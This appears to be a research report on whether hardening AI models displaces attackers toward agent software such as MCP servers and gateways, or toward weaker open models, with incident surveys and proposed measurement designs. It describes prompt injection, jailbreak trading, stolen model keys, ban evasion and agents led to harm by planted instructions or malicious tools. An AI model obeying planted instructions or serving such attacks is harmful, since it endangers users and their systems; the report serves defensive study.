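Mittwald, a German web host, ran an MCP server that let customers manage their websites through AI assistants. An attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October 2026, exploited the flaw on 27 October and went unnoticed until 4 November. The company found 56 compromised customer projects.

The attacker took session tokens, which prove to a website that a user has already logged in. Anyone holding such a token needs neither the password nor the second login step (David, 2026, *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*). Only customers who had used the MCP server were affected, so the new connection had created the risk. But the attacker had also opened test accounts and tried simple attacks elsewhere on the platform, so they seem to have been looking for any way into the web host and happened to find one in its agent software.

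Mittwald's managing director believes the attacker used AI tools, because some steps followed each other within seconds. Martin (2026) points out in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the company gave no other evidence and that ordinary scripts are also faster than people. A second attack came in the night before 12 November. Mittwald again shut down customer logins, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Mittwald*.

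The same week, the blockchain infrastructure company Chainstack said that an intruder had reached one of its production databases through a test environment. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) reports that an MCP server in the test environment required no login and had full administrative rights over a group of machines. The intruder used compromised machine accounts to move from the test systems into production. The information at risk included customers' names and email addresses.

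### What the attackers wanted

| Case | Apparent goal | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Open MCP decoy, May–July 2026 | Credentials, including for AI models | Around the model |
| LiteLLM gateway | Model keys, database access, mining | Around the model |
| RAGFlow | Model keys | Around the model |
| Kestra | Mining, stored secrets | Around the model |
| Decoys running agent frameworks | Mining | Probably through the model |
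| Poisoned LiteLLM releases | Credentials, especially model keys in October | Around the model |
| Fake MCP servers on GitHub | Cryptocurrency | Around the model |
| Mittwald | Access to customers' projects, for an unknown purpose | Around the model |
| Chainstack | Access to a customer database | Around the model |

Attackers already had most of these goals when they targeted cloud servers before agents existed. Ransom may be another goal. Wiz reports that other researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks on LiteLLM, but none of these cases included a known ransom demand.

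*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six machines that stole 53 decoy cloud credentials in six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried the credential on the cheapest AI model that Amazon's service offered. The thieves disguised their scanner as a legitimate web crawler, which is an old trick, but the demand for model access is newer. Stolen access can be resold or used directly, so attackers may want a gateway's keys even if they have never tried to hijack an agent.

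The table probably makes attacks through the model look rarer than they are. A decoy server waits for connections and doesn't read emails or browse the web, so it can't encounter instructions that an attacker has planted there. A stolen key or a miner also leaves evidence that investigators know how to find, but a user may never notice that an assistant left a message out of a summary.

### Three explanations for the rise

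Reported attacks on agent software increased between 2025 and 2026. Attackers may have moved from hardened models to agent software, the software may have attracted people who were already breaking into servers, or researchers may have become better at noticing attacks. These explanations would lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
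| Displacement | People who used prompt injection switch to the scaffolding, and injection declines, especially against the most robust models | Models became harder to hijack, but no group is known to have switched, and injection continued |
| New opportunity | Existing criminals add agent software to their targets as more of it goes online and its flaws become public | Attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole credentials, often soon after a flaw became public |
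| Better detection | Reports increase with the number of decoys and investigations, while attacks on an unchanged decoy stay level | More companies ran decoys, but activity also rose sharply on a single decoy |

Better detection must account for part of the increase. The decoys of 2025 and 2026 also differed. The 2026 MCP server offered visitors a shell and a store of secrets, so it may have held their attention longer than GreyNoise's decoys would have in any year. Labelling also affects the count. Microsoft classes Kestra as an AI workload, but many organisations use it for workflows without AI, and a few years earlier the same break-in might have counted as an ordinary server attack.

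Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products or services, including Pillar Security, Zenity, Sekoia, OX, Apiiro, Microsoft and Wiz, which ends its account with a list of its own products. Their findings may still be true, since GreyNoise also had products to promote and reported that almost nothing had happened. But a company whose decoys attract no attacks in 2026 has less reason to publish, so the published cases may exaggerate the change. The accounts from LiteLLM, Mittwald and Chainstack are valuable partly because these companies had no commercial reason to invent a break-in.

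Detection can't explain all of the increase, because more decoys elsewhere would not cause tool calls on one MCP server to rise from 39 to 877. Growth in the number of targets would not cause that by itself either. Trend Micro counted 492 exposed MCP servers in July 2025 and 1,467 in April 2026. Each server would have received fewer attacks if the same attackers had divided their efforts among three times as many servers, and about as many as before if they had scanned the whole internet. A rise on one server requires more attackers or more activity from existing ones.

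That rise could reflect new opportunity, with attackers responding to the growing number of targets. When few organisations run a program, writing a tool to exploit it may not be worth the effort. Once thousands do, the same tool can become profitable, and other criminals can copy it. The attacks on LiteLLM fit this account, since attackers acted within a day or two of learning about a flaw. The attack at Mittwald also fits, since the attacker tried several parts of an ordinary hosting platform.

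The case for displacement rests mainly on timing and incentives. Models became much harder to hijack between late 2025 and autumn 2026, while gateways still held valuable keys and were poorly protected. But criminals were exploiting Langflow by May 2025, before most of that hardening. The 2026 intruders also used the skills of people who break into servers, so if they had switched targets, they had probably been attacking other servers rather than models.

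Attackers still use prompt injection, but displacement remains possible because some could have switched methods while others carried on. Finding a group known for prompt injection that later exploited gateway flaws would be much better evidence of displacement, but these reports seldom identify the attackers or describe what they did before. For now, new opportunities explain more of the recorded attacks than displacement does, and better detection adds to the apparent rise.

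## People who misuse models: switching models and stealing access

Some people who use or buy stolen model keys want help that an AI company would refuse to give. In these cases the offender is the model's user, and hardening consists of refusals, classifiers that block suspicious requests, and account bans.

Someone who is refused or banned can give up or go ahead without AI. They can keep trying on the same service, with a new account if necessary. They can switch to another company's model or to an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. They can also steal someone else's account or API key.

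A user whose request is refused may also settle for a less harmful version of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking user who produced propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The user wanted Claude to name real people as militants, hoping the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user turned to claims from anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, but it probably put fewer people in danger.

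Others stay because the model is still useful for work it doesn't refuse. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a Chinese hacking group used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research, even though Gemini refused to build tools that broke Google's rules.

### What cybercriminals tell each other

The broadest evidence on ordinary offenders comes from their posts on cybercrime forums and chat channels. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million of these posts. They collected 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. The study appeared in March 2026, and a later revision added threads up to July.

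Many of these threads have little to do with AI, because a thread was included if even one post contained a word such as "model". Two researchers therefore read 3,203 threads closely, 600 from random samples and 2,603 that an AI model had picked out as discussions of AI-assisted programming. The AI model's selection would have been misleading on its own, because it left out uses of AI that were much more common in the random samples.

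Forum users talked about AI far more than they used it successfully for hacking. Experienced programmers used it for routine coding and error checking, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from AI. AI made a bigger difference to people who already mass-produced content for spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams. From January 2026, many forum users began using Claude for programming, but mostly to write ordinary software. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results.

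The threads also show how people responded when models refused their requests. In 2023, sellers advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, but the self-described developers of one later admitted that it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT. Interest moved to jailbreaking mainstream models. After late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. They began sharing jailbreaks for open models instead. These jailbreaks keep working because no company can update a downloaded copy of a model, but the open models were slower, needed a lot of computing power and gave much worse results.

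This looks like displacement from stronger models to weaker ones. Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusals and similar protections add enough difficulty to keep many people from misusing AI on a large scale. But they write that such measures "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers".

The evidence that refusals held most people back is weaker than it may seem. Forum users complained about poor code even from models that didn't refuse, so low uptake could mean that the tools weren't very useful to them. Someone with a working jailbreak also has a reason to keep it private, since publicity would help companies block it. And the archive covers forums that anyone can join, not the private groups where more capable criminals may talk. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming cybercrime, people would be selling AI-based tools and services on the forums, and they found very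 few.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest measuring the effect of refusals by tracking what people charge for forbidden material. In 2023 one forum user was selling fake nude images of real women for $1 each, which suggests that many customers could not easily make them. If protections improve, the price should rise. If a mainstream product drops its protections, the price should collapse, because customers can make the images themselves. Something like this may have happened in early 2026, when users of Grok, the social network X's chatbot, could produce sexualised images of real people with no special skill. Hughes and colleagues did not collect prices over time, so nobody has yet tested the idea.

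Anthropic reports more alarming cases of misuse by individuals. One French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. These cases support the view that refusals fail to stop some determined people. They are still consistent with the finding that most forum users gained little, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases.

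### Refused and banned users who carried on

A company can see when its model refuses a request, but rarely what the user does next. In the clearest known case, OpenAI found out because the user returned. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan an online campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators then found the campaign's hashtag and memes on several websites.

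The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but it's unclear whether the user switched models. The wider operation already ran Chinese open models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers, and its hundreds of staff could have written the plan themselves. The campaign achieved little. Most of the posts that OpenAI found had no likes or replies, and the campaign's most popular meme on the art website Pixiv had 108 views. ChatGPT's help might not have changed that, since OpenAI found in other cases that reaching an audience depended more on which accounts posted the material than on whether AI had produced it.

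Companies can also detect when people switch models by comparing their investigations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence campaign that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to the people behind an operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024. The timing is consistent with displacement, but these people may have been using both companies' models all along.

In another case, only part of the work seems to have moved. OpenAI exposed Stop News, a Russian influence operation, in 2024 and later caught its operators using ChatGPT again. They made far fewer images with it than before and instead asked for scripts and scene descriptions, apparently to feed into other companies' video generators. OpenAI inferred this from the requests and from matching videos on TikTok, but could not confirm which service had produced the videos. The operators may have moved this work because of the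 ban, or because they wanted video and found a better tool for it.

OpenAI also banned a group of Chinese-language accounts whose users were writing phishing emails and asking ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. Because they were already exploring DeepSeek, the ban may only have sped up any later switch to it.

Users may also choose between models from the same company. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, all the misuse that Anthropic reported between December 2025 and August 2026 involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no hacking with Fable or Mythos, and says their safeguards make them much less useful for hacking. Offenders may have avoided these models because of the safeguards, but higher prices or a shorter time on sale could also explain it.

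None of this shows how often displacement happens. The company can't tell a refused user who gives up from one who succeeds elsewhere, because both stop sending requests.

### Why people steal access

A stolen key usually gives access to the same model with the same refusals, but it can let a banned person back in, hide who is using the model and pass the bill to someone else. The theft counts as displacement caused by hardening only if the thief, or the thief's customer, would otherwise have used the model openly and been refused or banned.

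The case that fits best is a network Microsoft calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), its members used customers' exposed login details to get into accounts with AI services. The models' protections still applied to the stolen accounts, but the members also had tools for getting around them. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports that they sold access along with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities and other banned content. The buyers were paying for something AI companies refused to provide, so refusals created at least part of the demand.

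The pursuit of free computing better explains much of the activity in the 35,000 attack sessions on Pillar Security's decoys. The part that Cohen and Fogel call Operation Bizarre Bazaar worked as a supply chain. Automated scanners looked for AI servers that strangers could reach. Within two to eight hours on average, other machines tested which models were available and how well they answered. A website then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

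The usual targets included servers on which organisations ran open models without a password. A thief could have downloaded those models, so breaking in gave them the use of someone else's hardware but no extra way past refusals. The discount also suggests that many buyers wanted cheaper access, because people desperate for help that models usually refuse might pay more than the normal price. But stolen access may stop working at any time, which would lower its price whatever the buyer wanted it for. Cohen and Fogel don't report what the customers did with the models.

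The forums provide some evidence about buyers. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts and many requests for help with evading bans. Users were also quickly reaching their subscription limits and looking for cheap premium accounts. Both motives are therefore real, but the study doesn't estimate how common each is.

Anthropic points out that a stolen key also lets the thief hide behind the owner's identity, which is useful to anyone who expects a ban. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month, mixing the attacks with the owners' normal traffic. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

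A Russian-speaking group had a different reason to steal keys. It already had access through working keys of its own, but after breaking into an AI vendor it switched to the vendor's keys, which gave it free computing and better cover. It also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. That suggests it wanted a more capable model, not just one with fewer refusals.

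Other users open new accounts to replace banned ones, rather than stealing accounts. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described automated systems that open new accounts and pool access to several companies' models. Google's analysts think the people behind these systems want to avoid safety restrictions and fees. When one account is banned, these users may simply switch to another in the pool.

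Buyers of cheap access can become victims too. One group advertised discounted access to Claude, but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their Anthropic logins. Forum users also noticed more fake sellers in 2026. This fraud makes evading bans riskier, although AI companies deserve no credit for that.

### How much worse is the alternative?

Moving to a weaker model is partly benign displacement, because the user gets less help. In early 2026, some criminals still seemed to find the difference in quality important. The sellers of Xanthorox, a hacking toolkit, advertised it as an independent AI running on their own servers. Google's investigators found that it relied on commercial models, including Gemini, and closed the accounts involved. An equally good open model would have spared the sellers the risk of losing those accounts, though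 they may also have wanted to avoid paying for hardware.

How much people lose by switching to a weaker model depends on the task. A fairly weak model may write scam messages well enough for a fraudster, while finding a new flaw in a browser may require one of the best models. Forum users' complaints about open models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to models released since then.

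An example with invented figures shows the strength of the objection that open models are improving. A leading model refuses 100 people who would each have caused 10 more units of harm with its help than without AI. Some give up, and the others switch to an open model. As that model improves, each person who switches does more harm, and more people find it worthwhile to switch.

| Open model's help, compared with the refused model | People who switch | Extra harm they cause | Extra harm prevented |
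|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 180 | 82% |
| 60% | 70 | 420 | 58% |
| 90% | 80 | 720 | 28% |

The leading models are improving too, so the gap may not close, but harm can still grow if the gap stays the same. If both models became twice as helpful to offenders and 60 people still switched, refusals would still prevent 82% of the extra harm in the first row, but the remaining harm would double from 180 to 360. Refusals would also still delay offenders' access to each new capability, giving defenders time to repair flaws before offenders could use an open model to find them.

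Switching to an open model also hides the user's requests from AI companies. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi because the user came back to have a report edited. If the user had edited the report with DeepSeek or Qwen as well, OpenAI might never have connected the refused request with the memes that appeared two weeks later.

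## How a shift from models to agent software could be detected

To find out whether attackers are moving from models to agent software, researchers would need to count attacks on each, before and after models become harder to hijack. Criminologists already make comparisons like this, and the designs below adapt their methods to AI agents. These designs are proposals, not established practice, and the incident counts in the examples are invented.

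### A displacement quotient for AI agents

Bowers and Johnson's weighted displacement quotient compares a protected area with a neighbouring area and a control area. For AI agents, the same comparison can be made between routes of attack instead of areas.

The protected route is attacking an agent through its model, and the neighbouring route is attacking the same kinds of agent in ways that bypass the model. The control is attacks on unrelated web software, such as programs for running online shops. These attacks rise and fall with computer crime in general, but a more robust AI model shouldn't affect them.

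The "after" period should start on the date when agents in use switched to the more robust model. The developer's release date is a poor substitute because many companies keep using an older model for months.

| Incidents | Before | After | Expected after, if they had followed the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the model | 100 | 50 | 110 | 60 fewer |
| Around the model | 40 | 90 | 44 | 46 more |
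| Control | 200 | 220 | | |

The quotient is −46 ÷ 60, or −0.77. Taken at face value, this means attacks through the agent software replaced about three quarters of the prevented attacks.

But suppose the number of agent installations doubled over the same period, while the number of sites running the control software stayed the same. Attackers then had twice as many targets on both routes. Adjusted for this growth, incidents through the model fell from 100 to 25 and incidents around it rose from 40 to 45. The control's 10% increase would by itself have raised the 40 to 44, so the quotient is only −0.01 and the apparent displacement almost disappears.

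The next table keeps all the incident counts and changes only the growth in installations.

| Growth in installations | Quotient | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.77 | Heavy displacement |
| 50% | −0.21 | Some displacement |
| 100% | −0.01 | Neither |
| 200% | +0.15 | Diffusion of benefits |

An error in the growth figure can therefore reverse the conclusion. The adjustment also assumes that attacks increase in proportion to the number of targets. They may increase more slowly if attackers are short of time, or faster if a program has to become popular before anyone writes a tool to attack it.

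The two routes may also need different exposure figures, because a company can run hundreds of agents behind one gateway. Exposure to planted text depends on how many agents read outside content, while exposure to gateway break-ins depends on how many gateways there are. If the number of agents doubled and the number of gateways grew by 50%, the quotient in the example would be −0.19.

### How many installations are there?

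Nobody has a reliable figure for the growth in agent software. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports 12,520 publicly reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026, whereas Trend Micro counted 1,467 exposed servers the same month. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) lists both figures without explaining the gap. The search method may explain part of it, because 38.5% of the services Censys found respond only to requests that include the server's name, and a scan of IP addresses would miss them. Excluding those services still leaves 7,697, about five times Trend Micro's figure.

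Censys had been looking for MCP services for only four days. Eight days later its total had passed 21,000, an increase of about two thirds. Some of the added servers were new, but the scanner was probably also finding many that had already been online. A researcher who divided the number of attacks by each total would conclude that attacks per server had fallen by 40%, even if the actual numbers of attacks and servers had stayed the same.

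Calculating growth by combining different companies' counts is even riskier. Knostic found 1,862 exposed servers in an earlier scan. In December 2025, Bitsight found roughly 1,000 without access controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). Comparing Bitsight's figure with Censys' would suggest twelvefold growth in under five months, whereas Trend Micro's own two counts show the number tripling in nine months. A study should take its growth figure from one scanner that hasn't changed its method.

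Detecting a shift also requires deciding what to count. The 12,520 services ran on 8,758 internet addresses, one of which hosted 177 of them, so a single break-in there could expose all 177. At least one of the servers was probably a honeypot. The services also differ in how attractive they are to attackers. Censys classed 687 as offering control over a computer, for example by running commands, while 1,141 offered no functions.

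Counts of published software don't show how widely it is used, since a program may have thousands of users or none. Chen, An and colleagues collected 64,611 different MCP servers for *Rethinking MCP Security* (2026). Counting only the vulnerable ones wouldn't help much, because security scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky, and fewer than half of the alerts that the researchers checked by hand were correct.

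Exposure can also fall. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that Censys confirmed 63,070 live OpenClaw installations on 31 March 2026, far fewer than at the February peak. If attacks on OpenClaw had stayed level over those weeks, the risk to each remaining installation would have risen.

These scans cover only software that accepts connections from the internet. Knostic points out that many MCP servers may run on private networks. An email assistant that accepts no incoming connections wouldn't appear either, although anyone can send it planted text. AI companies could fill much of this gap by publishing rounded monthly totals of agent sessions that read outside content.

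### Could chance hide a real shift?

Even with a perfect count of installations, a small study could miss displacement. If installations double and the control rises by 10%, the expected number of incidents around the model without displacement is 88 (40 × 2 × 1.1). If a quarter of the recorded fall of 50 incidents through the model came from attackers moving to the scaffolding, that would add about 12 incidents. But a count of 88 typically varies by about 9 through chance alone, so a total of 100 would not be surprising even if no attackers had moved.

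The true standard deviation is about 19, not 9, because the figure of 88 is an estimate from three other counts. The 40 earlier incidents are a particularly weak basis for it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 12 extra incidents, the study would need roughly 18 times as many incidents of every kind, including about 1,800 through the model before the upgrade.

A larger shift would be easier to detect. With twice as many installations, the expected number of incidents through the model without the upgrade would have been 220, so hardening arguably prevented 170 rather than 50. If a quarter of those attacks had moved, about 42 more incidents would have bypassed the model. The original study would have about a 60% chance of detecting that increase.

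These calculations optimistically treat incidents as independent. One group with an automated tool can break into dozens of gateways in a weekend, so real counts will vary more than calculated.

*The WDD test with different area sizes* (Wheeler, 2021) adapts an earlier test for displacement to areas of unequal size, and the number of installations could be used in place of area. The 90 later incidents then become 45 for each original installation, with a standard deviation of 4.7 (half the square root of 90). Wheeler also simulates the test, and researchers could use such simulations before collecting data to check how many incidents they need.

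The quotient becomes meaningless if the model has barely improved. Cahill (2011) studied the redevelopment of a housing estate in Washington in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*. In the first year, property crime on the estate hardly fell relative to the control, and the quotients for two rings of surrounding streets were −46 and −60. When Cahill compared the same starting year with a later year, when most of the work was done, the quotients were +3.92 and +4.75.

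Attackers also need time to discover that a model has changed, so the choice of period could affect an AI study just as much. Researchers should set the periods and the control before they see the results, and publish the underlying counts along with the quotient.

### Four stronger designs

Better designs compare cases that differ mainly in the model's robustness. Researchers could compare companies that upgrade at different times, set up decoys with more and less robust models, follow the same attackers over time, or run contests in which testers choose how to attack. The table shows how to interpret the results of each design.

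| Design | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different upgrade dates | Attacks around the model rise at upgraded companies, compared with those still waiting | These attacks fall at upgraded companies | The two groups change by the same amount |
| Paired decoys | Visitors who try planted text go on to attack the gateway more often if the model is strong | Decoys with strong models receive fewer attacks on the gateway | Gateway attacks are equally common |
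| Same attackers | Users of planted text turn to gateways after their targets upgrade, more often than similar attackers whose targets did not | They also attack gateways and unhardened agents less | They change no more than the other attackers |
| Contests | Testers facing a strong model make more attempts on the scaffolding | They make fewer attempts on the scaffolding and stop sooner | They try the scaffolding equally often |

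### Companies that upgrade at different dates

Suppose one group of companies moves to a more robust model in March and a similar group does so in September. Between those dates, the second group shows what would have happened to the first without the upgrade, because newly published flaws, better detection and growing criminal interest in agents should affect both. If gateway break-ins rise from 20 to 32 in the first group and from 20 to 22 in the second, the upgrade may account for 10 of the first group's 12 additional break-ins.

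Companies that upgrade early are probably also quicker to repair their gateways, which would hide displacement. An AI provider could avoid this by randomly choosing when each customer gets the new model. The next best option is to study what happens when a provider retires an old model, because careful and careless companies then have to switch together. Either way, researchers would need to check that the agent software didn't change at the same time.

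The harder problem is that attackers can respond to the whole market. If enough models become robust, criminals may stop writing planted text and attack every gateway they can, including those at companies still using the old model. Break-ins might then rise from 20 to 32 in both groups, and comparing the groups would show no displacement. Alternatively, attackers may send more planted text to the waiting companies, which would make the upgrade look more protective than it was. Gonzalez-Navarro had to avoid the same error when studying car theft in Mexico.

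A provider could reduce the problem by upgrading almost all its customers in some industries and very few in others. Attackers who specialise in one industry would then face mostly strong or mostly weak models. This wouldn't help with attackers who scan the whole internet.

### Paired decoys

In the decoy experiment, each honeypot would run the same agent, tools and gateway, but researchers would randomly assign it a strong or a weak model. Each would also need an inbox or a public form that the agent reads, since an ordinary decoy server gives attackers no way to plant text. Researchers could place different fake credentials on each route. If an attacker later tried to use one, the researchers would know which route it came from.

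*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) is a partial precedent. It rebuilds reported failures of AI agents offline, each with a matched control that lacks only the hazard thought to have caused the failure. In one example, an agent's software tests share a database with a live website, and in the control they use a temporary one. Five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs.

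That experiment also separates planted instructions from malicious or altered tools and packages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in the cases with planted instructions, but it caused harm in 62% of runs with a malicious or altered tool or package. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 28% and 67%. The experiment had no live attackers, so it can't show whether someone who failed with planted text would have tried a malicious package next. The decoys would let attackers make that choice.

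Detecting a shift would also require many visitors. If 10% of the people who tried planted text on a weak model went on to attack the gateway, compared with 15% on a strong one, researchers would need nearly 700 such visitors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only 24 operators exploited the open MCP decoy of summer 2026, and *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* reported no attacks specific to MCP.

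Researchers could easily record the wrong behaviour. *Ghost Without Shell* (Valeros, Sladić and Garcia, 2026) reports on 11 decoys that accepted remote logins for 15 days. Of 177,622 sessions with a successful login, 99.23% were non-interactive, meaning that the visitor didn't open a shell and type. A study that counted only long, interactive visits would have missed almost all of these sessions. Automated tools that try every known attack would also add the same background activity to both groups, making a real difference between them harder to see.

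One attacker may visit several decoys, so the analysis should count attackers rather than sessions. An intruder who hijacked a decoy could use its agent to attack other people. Blocking the decoy's outgoing connections would prevent this, but might reveal that it was a decoy.

### Following the same attackers

The most direct evidence would be a group that relied on planted text, failed against a hardened model and then began to exploit gateways. Investigators can sometimes recognise a group by its servers, malware or cryptocurrency wallets. AI companies could add information about banned accounts and stolen keys.

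A few such cases would prove that displacement happens, but not that hardening causes much of it, because criminals pick up new methods anyway. Suppose 12 of 40 tracked groups turn to gateways after their targets upgrade. If 10 of 40 similar groups do the same although their targets kept the old model, the 12 cases are only weak evidence that hardening caused the shift.

Groups that vanish are harder to interpret, because they may have given up or may have changed their servers and carried on unseen. The interviews with people arrested in Jersey City had a similar weakness. Groups also sell stolen access to each other, so finding the same key in two attacks doesn't prove that the same people carried out both. This design also misses new offenders who replace the old ones.

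*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, warns that attackers who know what incident reports record could design attacks that don't show up in them. If reports covered planted text better than stolen gateway keys, skilled groups that switched from planting text to stealing keys would seem to have stopped attacking.

### Contests with a choice of route

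Existing competitions, such as Gray Swan's, usually prescribe the route of attack. A contest to detect displacement would instead set a goal, such as obtaining a fake password, and let participants attack through planted text, a malicious plug-in or a flaw in the gateway. The organisers would randomly assign each participant a strong or a weak model without saying which.

Contests have an advantage over real incidents because the organisers can record failed attempts and the hours spent on each route. Those hours would provide an estimate of how much effort an attack takes, which benchmarks don't measure.

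The rules could themselves create displacement, however. If participants must work for eight hours, any time they don't spend on planted text has to go to other attacks, whereas real attackers can stop. The organisers could make giving up a realistic choice by offering participants fair pay for other work at any point.

Participants may also differ from criminals. They face no risk of arrest, and people who enter a prompt injection contest are likely to be good at writing planted text but may know little about breaking into servers, which would make displacement look rarer than it is. Recruiting specialists in both skills would show whether attackers change methods or different people replace them.

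### Catalogues of exploited flaws

Some of the data for a simple before-and-after comparison already exist. In August 2026 CISA added a flaw in the agent-building program Langflow to its catalogue of exploited flaws, in the same update as one in the web server Apache Tomcat, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026). The catalogue could therefore supply cases both for agent software, where attacks might shift, and for a control group of ordinary software such as Tomcat.

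The control matters a great deal in 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to the catalogue by 27 November, up 45% from 224 in 2025. If the control in the invented example had grown by 45% instead of 10%, the quotient after adjusting for installations would have been +0.11, and the same incidents around the model would have suggested a diffusion of benefits.

However, the catalogue can't serve as the control as it stands, because it counts flaws, not attacks, and includes agent software. Its entries can also be hard to sort. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) mentions Starlette alongside LiteLLM and Kestra. Starlette is a general toolkit for building web services, and many programs that use it have nothing to do with AI.

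Researchers should also save their own copies of the vulnerability catalogues they use, because someone who repeats a study a year later might otherwise get different results without knowing why. According to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*, CISA edits existing entries, for example when it learns that ransomware groups have used a flaw. CISA's older files remain available, but two European catalogues, from ENISA and CIRCL, have no public history.

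### What incident databases record

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to recording the route of entry. It describes 487 records from 2022 to September 2026, each with a category for how the incident began, such as prompt injection, a malicious component or a conventional software flaw. General AI incident databases don't consistently collect this information.

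These categories don't quite match the two routes, because plug-ins that fool the model and plug-ins that run their own code would both count as malicious components. Another 113 records fall under "other". Kumar and colleagues describe fields for the target and its vendor, but not for the version of the model.

The registry is also far too small for the comparison above. Only 110 of its records describe attacks or attempts in the wild, and those cover all routes over almost five years. Most of the others describe flaws that researchers reported or demonstrated. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, 75 came from a single website, so if one writer there changed topics, it could be mistaken for a change in crime.

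Wang and colleagues' catalogue has the same problem. Of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 76 were prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild, only two were prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. If researchers lose interest in prompt injection because models now resist it, the number of recorded cases will fall even if criminals use it as often as before.

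That catalogue can't show a move to gateways either. It includes only events in which an agent took a harmful action through a tool, and attackers can steal keys from a gateway without that. Shares can also mislead here, as they did in SafeClawArena. The number of incidents with an attacker rose from 50 in 2025 to 59 in the first ten months of 2026, but their share of the cases eligible for replication fell from 79% to 43% because accidents increased much faster.

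Campaigns are also hard to count. The Agent Incident Registry gives a campaign one record however many victims it has. One planted text that hijacks agents at 50 companies would therefore count once, while 50 unrelated gateway break-ins would count 50 times. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count repeated failures as an unsettled question.

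### What companies have to report

Compulsory reports could avoid some of these biases, but current laws mainly require reports of harm. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised agent doesn't trigger this duty unless the attack leads to one of the listed harms, such as a death or serious damage to property. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

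California's law covers "critical safety incidents" at companies that develop the most advanced models, and New York has adopted the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as covering events such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, so a hijacked email assistant or a stolen gateway key would rarely qualify.

No law or widely used system collects near misses, which would include blocked attacks. Researchers studying displacement need data on blocked attacks as much as on successful ones. If incidents through the model fall by half, attackers may be trying half as often, or they may be trying just as often but succeeding half as often. Only a drop in attempts would suggest that they had given up or gone elsewhere.

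### The missing fields

The most useful field to add to incident reports would be the route of entry. Investigators could record whether the attack would still have succeeded if the model had ignored every planted instruction. They would need "unknown" as an option besides yes and no, because many victims won't have the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing reports rely largely on public information, which leaves out activity logs and details of the agent's tools.

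The other essential field is the model in use, including its exact version and the date of the last change. Reporting templates tend to describe the product instead. The European Commission's template has fields for software versions and serial numbers, according to Sidhu and colleagues, while one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also has a field for documentation of the model. Pustozerova and colleagues propose recording 17 kinds of information about a compromised agent, including its tools and its messages with other agents, but their list has no separate entry for the model's version.

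The name of the hijacked model should come from the log of the request itself, not just from the reporter's memory. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually because a number, a date or the name of a model was wrong. The hijacked model may also differ from the one the company chose, as when Anthropic's safeguards passed requests for Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8.

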